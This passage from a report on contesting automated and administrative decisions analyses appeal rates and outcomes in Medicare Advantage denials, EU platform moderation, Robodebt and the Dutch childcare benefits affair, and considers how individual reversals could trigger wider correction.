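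## How often challenges are made, succeed and change the system

A right to challenge repairs only the decisions that people actually challenge. The share of wrongful decisions it repairs is the product of three rates:

share repaired = share who know they can challenge × share of those who do × share of those who win

Suppose that 10,000 of the benefits agency's 20,000 errors go against the claimant. If 60 percent of these people know they can challenge, 10 percent of those who know do so, and 80 percent of those who do so win, the number of errors the agency repairs is

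10,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 480

or 4.8 percent. Of the 10,000 people, 6,000 know they can challenge, but only 600 do so.

Because the rates multiply, raising the lowest one can increase repairs the most. If reviewers recognised every good case, the agency would repair 600 errors. If every claimant knew about the right to challenge, it would repair 800. If 30 percent instead of 10 percent of those who knew filed a challenge, it would repair 1,440.

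Organisations seldom publish any of these rates. They are more likely to publish the share of all challengers who win, which differs from the third rate because it includes challengers whose original decision was correct.

### Medicare Advantage refusals

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. In 2024, about 33 million of them were in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These insurers often require "prior authorization", meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

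KFF, an American health policy research organisation, published the latest complete counts in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Of the appeals, 80.7 percent succeeded at least in part, so insurers wholly or partly reversed roughly 380,000 refusals, or about 9.3 percent of the total.

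We can't infer from the appeals that four-fifths of all the refusals were wrong, because people don't appeal at random. Doctors are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case and an office that handles paperwork well, but some very ill patients give up on strong cases. Even if every successful appeal corrected a real error and every failed one confirmed a correct refusal, the error rate for all refusals could be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 97.8 percent, if they were all wrong.

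Narrowing that range requires examining refusals that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did so in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022), using a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. An estimated 13 percent of refusals were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed some of these within three months, mostly after appeals, and the reversals amounted to 3 percent of all refusals. Insurers therefore reversed roughly a quarter of the wrongful refusals in that time, though this estimate is based on only a handful of cases.

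In the same year, 80.7 percent of appeals succeeded. The gap between that figure and 13 percent shows how much appellants differ from everyone else. The number of wrong refusals that went unappealed in 2024 would be about 470,000 at the 13 percent rate and 2.9 million at the 80.7 percent rate.

HHS OIG's later report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests to enter a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals and won 95 percent of the appeals. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care, and was concerned about the refusals that nobody appealed.

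The insurers' association AHIP replied that many refusals result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from doctors, according to Healthcare Dive. If so, some appeals succeed because the doctor sends better documents, and the first decision may have been reasonable. But patients whose doctors never corrected the paperwork may have needed the care just as much.

In 2025 insurers overturned 67 percent of the refusals that patients appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The figure covers only the six largest insurers and weights them by enrolment, so it does not show that the success rate fell from 2024. The insurers did not have to publish how many refusals people appealed, so nobody can calculate what share of all refusals they reversed.

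The second rate matters less in Medicare Advantage because, if an insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer without the patient filing anything more. Success rates were lower in two other kinds of American insurance that lack this step, at 47 percent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider appeals more carefully. That is plausible, but these markets differ in many other ways.

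Nobody has published how many of these refusals began with software. In a survey of 93 insurers described in KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), 84 percent used AI or machine learning for a broad range of tasks, including prior authorization. A health professional must review every Medicare Advantage refusal based on medical necessity, so officially none is solely automated. Some patients dispute this. *AI-Generated Denials* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals". UnitedHealth has said that its tool does not decide coverage, and the courts have not settled the matter. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests that the inspector general studied, and patients who appealed its refusals won 97 percent of the time. That success rate suggests poor decisions,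 but it doesn't show whether a program or a hurried person made them.

### Platform moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge an online platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. They can complain to the platform for free or go to an independent out-of-court body. There are now eleven of these bodies, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*.

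The figures below come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the largest platforms' own reports, and from the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the out-of-court bodies.

| Route and period | Decisions challenged | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
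| Complaints to platforms, first two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Complaints to platforms, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million with a known outcome | 39.1% |
| All out-of-court bodies, second half of 2025 | 7,770 decided | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, where it saw the content | About 2,900 decided | 59% |

Very few people take disputes beyond the platform. In the second half of 2025, about 27.6 million complaints failed and people took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, or about one for every 1,800 failed complaints.

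Much of the 85.5 percent may reflect missing evidence rather than wrong decisions by the platforms. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can rule for the user by default, and it did so in 72 percent of its decisions. Platforms lost 88 percent of the centre's cases overall, but only 59 percent of those in which the centre could look at the content.

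A default win may also do little for the user. The Centre's decisions don't bind platforms, which only have to engage with them in good faith, and platforms don't consistently report whether they comply. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. By March 2026 the Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms had sent enough content for it to review fewer than 150. Some reviews do change the outcome. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about a picture Facebook had removed, and Facebook restored it the following March.

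The Centre's caseload is growing quickly. It received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned about three-quarters of the decisions it could review, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). More disputes don't necessarily mean better control. Platforms pay the fees whether they win or lose, which Sullivan and colleagues argue rewards the bodies for how many cases they handle instead of how well they decide them.

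Most of the original decisions seem to be automated, at least at TikTok. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) says the company removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. A complaint may therefore be the first time a person reviews a post. The law requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise their decisions on complaints. But TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. If its roughly 3,700 moderators for the region had handled them all, each would have had about 34 every working day on top of their other work.

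TikTok's own figures show again why success rates and error rates differ. It reversed 46.2 percent of the 15.4 million decisions that users complained about in the second half of 2025, while later checks found that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in that period were correct, as Global Dating Insights reported. Both figures could be right if users mostly complain about bad decisions. However, TikTok made about 7.1 million reversals, nearly 7 percent of the number of uploads it removed in the following six months. An error rate of 2.4 percent would not produce that many unless a large share of the complaints concerned other things, such as suspended accounts.

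The platforms also influence how many people complain and what they can say. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process doesn't let users explain themselves or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If the finding is correct, a user like Maria, who knows a fact the system lacks, could only ask the company to review the same information. Platforms can also suspend people for plainly unfounded complaints, as YouTube did about 1.5 million times in six months. These suspensions may stop some abuse but may also discourage people with good cases.

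### Robodebt

A challenge process can work well for individuals while the rule that harmed them stays in force. The best-documented example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in 2023.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The scheme divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, so they would appear to have been overpaid. People in this position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

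Officials had used averages before, but they had usually made other inquiries too. From 2016, software compared the records, sent the letters and calculated the debts, with little or no human checking. Automation made the scheme much larger, but the method would have been unlawful even if clerks had calculated the debts by hand. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation.

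In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that a debt calculated from averages had no proper legal basis. Carney and other members set aside more debts for similar reasons. The government kept using averages to raise debts until November 2019, 32 months after the March 2017 ruling.

Several things kept these victories from changing the rule. The tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its welfare decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers couldn't rely on them. Each decision also settled only the case before it. The department could have appealed to a higher tier, which held public hearings, but it accepted its losses and kept applying the rule. It had no effective system for telling the people who could change the policy about important rulings. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to measure control by the number of decisions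 changed after a challenge, which would have made the department look fairly responsive.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation did not help either. The Ombudsman did not decide whether the scheme was lawful, and ministers and officials then cited the report in the scheme's defence. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the investigation.

Test cases in the Federal Court finally ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought the first for Madeleine Masterton in early 2019. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The department also cancelled the debt of the second claimant, Deanna Amato, but it had already taken her tax refund, so there was still a dispute about what it owed her. As a judgment approached, the government consulted its Solicitor-General, who advised that the method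 was unlawful. The government conceded the case in November 2019.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, a federal judge found when approving the settlement of a later class action. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing debts gave evidence to the royal commission.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australian claimants often won and the rule survived. Dutch parents often lost, because the courts agreed with the rule.

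The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority demanded the whole year's allowance back. A missing receipt for a few hundred euros could create a debt of more than €10,000. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected their childminding agency of fraud.

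Software played a smaller part in this affair than in Robodebt. From 2013 a model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The model influenced who came under suspicion, but officials made the decisions. The strict repayment rule came from their reading of the law, so replacing the model would not have removed the rule.

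A Dutch parliamentary committee investigated the affair and published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also the legislators who passed such a harsh law and the judges who applied it. Parents who appealed faced long delays and incomplete files, so they often could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, and each lost appeal made it harder for the next parent to win.

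A legal adviser at the authority, Sandra Palmen, also warned in a March 2017 memo that it had wronged parents in one fraud investigation and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group in August 2017, but the recommendation was not binding and the authority did not pay.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, kept pressing their cases. A few members of parliament and journalists used documents and repeated questions to show that the cases formed a pattern. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its strict interpretation and held that the authority could consider whether a repayment was proportionate. The government resigned in January 2021.

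The Dutch case shows a weakness in relying on appeals to correct a system, because an appeal tests a decision against the rule. When a court accepts a bad rule, people need a way to reach those who can rewrite it, in this case parliament.

### What affected people want from a challenge

Most proposals for contesting AI decisions come from experts, but *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with people who might need to contest one. All 21 had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read a fictional letter saying that the city had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental and might fine them up to €21,750. The letter gave them six weeks to object by phone and mentioned that the city used an AI system. The researchers had modelled this system on one that Amsterdam had planned but never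 used. The participants then saw an information sheet about it.

Besides a form and an explanation, the interviewees wanted to talk to officials or outside advisers to make sense of the information. They also wanted support from the city and from other people in the same position when they objected, and to know who in the administration was responsible for what. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision is cooperative work. In the repair calculation, this kind of help should raise the share of people who file. The study can't show by how much, because nobody in it had actually received such a letter.

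*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports an experiment in which 267 people judged the fairness of automated loan decisions. The researchers varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a person oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could appeal. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and a right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating.

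A later study in the same thesis did find that human intervention made decisions seem fairer. People's views depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from. Together, the studies suggest that telling people "a person oversees this system" without further explanation does little to reassure them. But a process can seem fair and still correct few errors. An agency could improve its fairness ratings by printing a right of appeal on every letter, even if hardly anyone appealed and no appeal succeeded.

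### Challenging a system together

A legal service chose and paid for the test cases that ended Robodebt, and a class action then won compensation for people who had never appealed. People who act as a group can raise all three rates in the repair calculation and can also dispute the rule itself.

Unions have helped workers bring challenges. In 2014 seven Houston teachers and their union sued over an algorithm whose scores the school district used to dismiss teachers. The vendor treated its method as a trade secret, so the teachers could not check their scores. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021) quotes their complaint that they could not "meaningfully challenge" a dismissal. In 2017 a judge allowed that claim to go to trial, and the district then agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

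Protest can work faster than a court. When the pandemic prevented school exams in 2020, the UK's exam regulator used an algorithm to set final grades. Students had no process for appealing them, but they protested in the streets, and within days the government replaced the grades with teachers' assessments. The students had unusual advantages. Unlike benefit claimants, who receive their letters separately, they all got their results on the same day and could see how widespread the problem was.

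People scattered in this way first need evidence that their cases are alike. European drivers for Uber and the Indian ride company Ola obtained some by using their GDPR right to see the data a company holds about them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for information about matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to hand over specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

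The proposed Digital Omnibus, which would also rewrite Article 22, could make it easier for companies to refuse such requests. People don't now have to say why they want their data. Under the proposal, a company could resist a request made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The European Commission presents the package as a simplification and estimates that it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The European Parliament was still discussing it in November 2026.

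Companies reasonably object when people demand thousands of documents mainly to force a settlement, but that purpose is hard to separate from legitimate ones. A driver who asks why an algorithm blocked their account wants to know whether the company processed their data lawfully, and also wants the job back. Maria would ask for her file to win her benefits claim, and an agency might call that purpose improper.

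Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers. They concluded that workers would have had to make more specific requests, contest refusals or find a lawyer to obtain information their employer already had. This is a prediction by an institute that represents workers' interests, and Parliament may change the text. Still, the drivers needed the companies' data to show what the companies' systems did, so limiting access to it would probably reduce successful challenges even if the right to challenge stayed the same.

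### Turning one reversal into a search

An agency can repair far more errors if each successful challenge makes it look for similar cases. Suppose half of the benefits agency's 10,000 errors against claimants come from ten faults in the program, each affecting 500 people. At a repair rate of 4.8 percent, about 24 people affected by each fault would win a challenge. If the first win for each fault leads the agency to find and correct the other cases, it repairs all 5,000 of these errors. It also repairs 240 of the remaining 5,000, for a total of 5,240 instead of 480.

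This works even for fairly rare faults. If a fault affects only 50 people and each has a 4.8 percent chance of winning a challenge, the chance that at least one of them wins is

1 − 0.952^50 ≈ 0.91

or about 91 percent. However, the calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent of the others'. If the fault affects only people who can't read the agency's letters, perhaps nobody will complain.

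In one case in the inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage, an insurer refused to pay for a patient's radiation therapy because its system had misread the dates of an earlier approval. The provider sent a screenshot of the approval, and the insurer paid and reported that it had corrected the system. The correction should protect later patients, but the audit does not state whether the insurer looked for earlier patients with the same problem.

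Australia eventually carried out such a search on a large scale. After the government gave up averaging, it used its own records to identify the people affected and refunded them without making each one appeal. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people. The search was feasible because one method had produced all the debts and the government could tell from its records where officials had used it. In the Netherlands, parents have had to apply for compensation and wait, often for years, for an assessment of their case. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

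Someone also has to notice when a reversal matters beyond one case. The royal commission recommended that Australia's welfare agency set up a system for identifying significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal publish them. Publication would help other claimants use a ruling even if the agency ignored it. For Medicare Advantage, HHS OIG has recommended that the government regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it, to find suspicious patterns of refusals. The responsible agency is testing more detailed data collection, but it did not say whether it agreed with a further recommendation to address whatever causes so many wrongful nursing facility refusals.

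Out-of-court bodies can find patterns too. Appeals Centre Europe has contributed to European regulators' work on systemic risks. When it reviewed platforms' decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, it overturned 70 percent of them. That rate gives regulators a good reason to investigate how platforms apply their hate speech rules, but the share of all such decisions that are wrong may differ, because the Centre sees only the cases people bring.

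The evidence that these mechanisms work comes from individual cases, and no study described here compares agencies that must search for similar errors with agencies that need not. The benefits agency could test the idea cheaply by searching for similar cases after a random half of its successful challenges and counting how many more errors it repaired. It could then run the remaining searches so that nobody lost out. It could also phone a random sample of people who had not challenged a refusal and check their records with them, to estimate how many wrong refusals went unchallenged.
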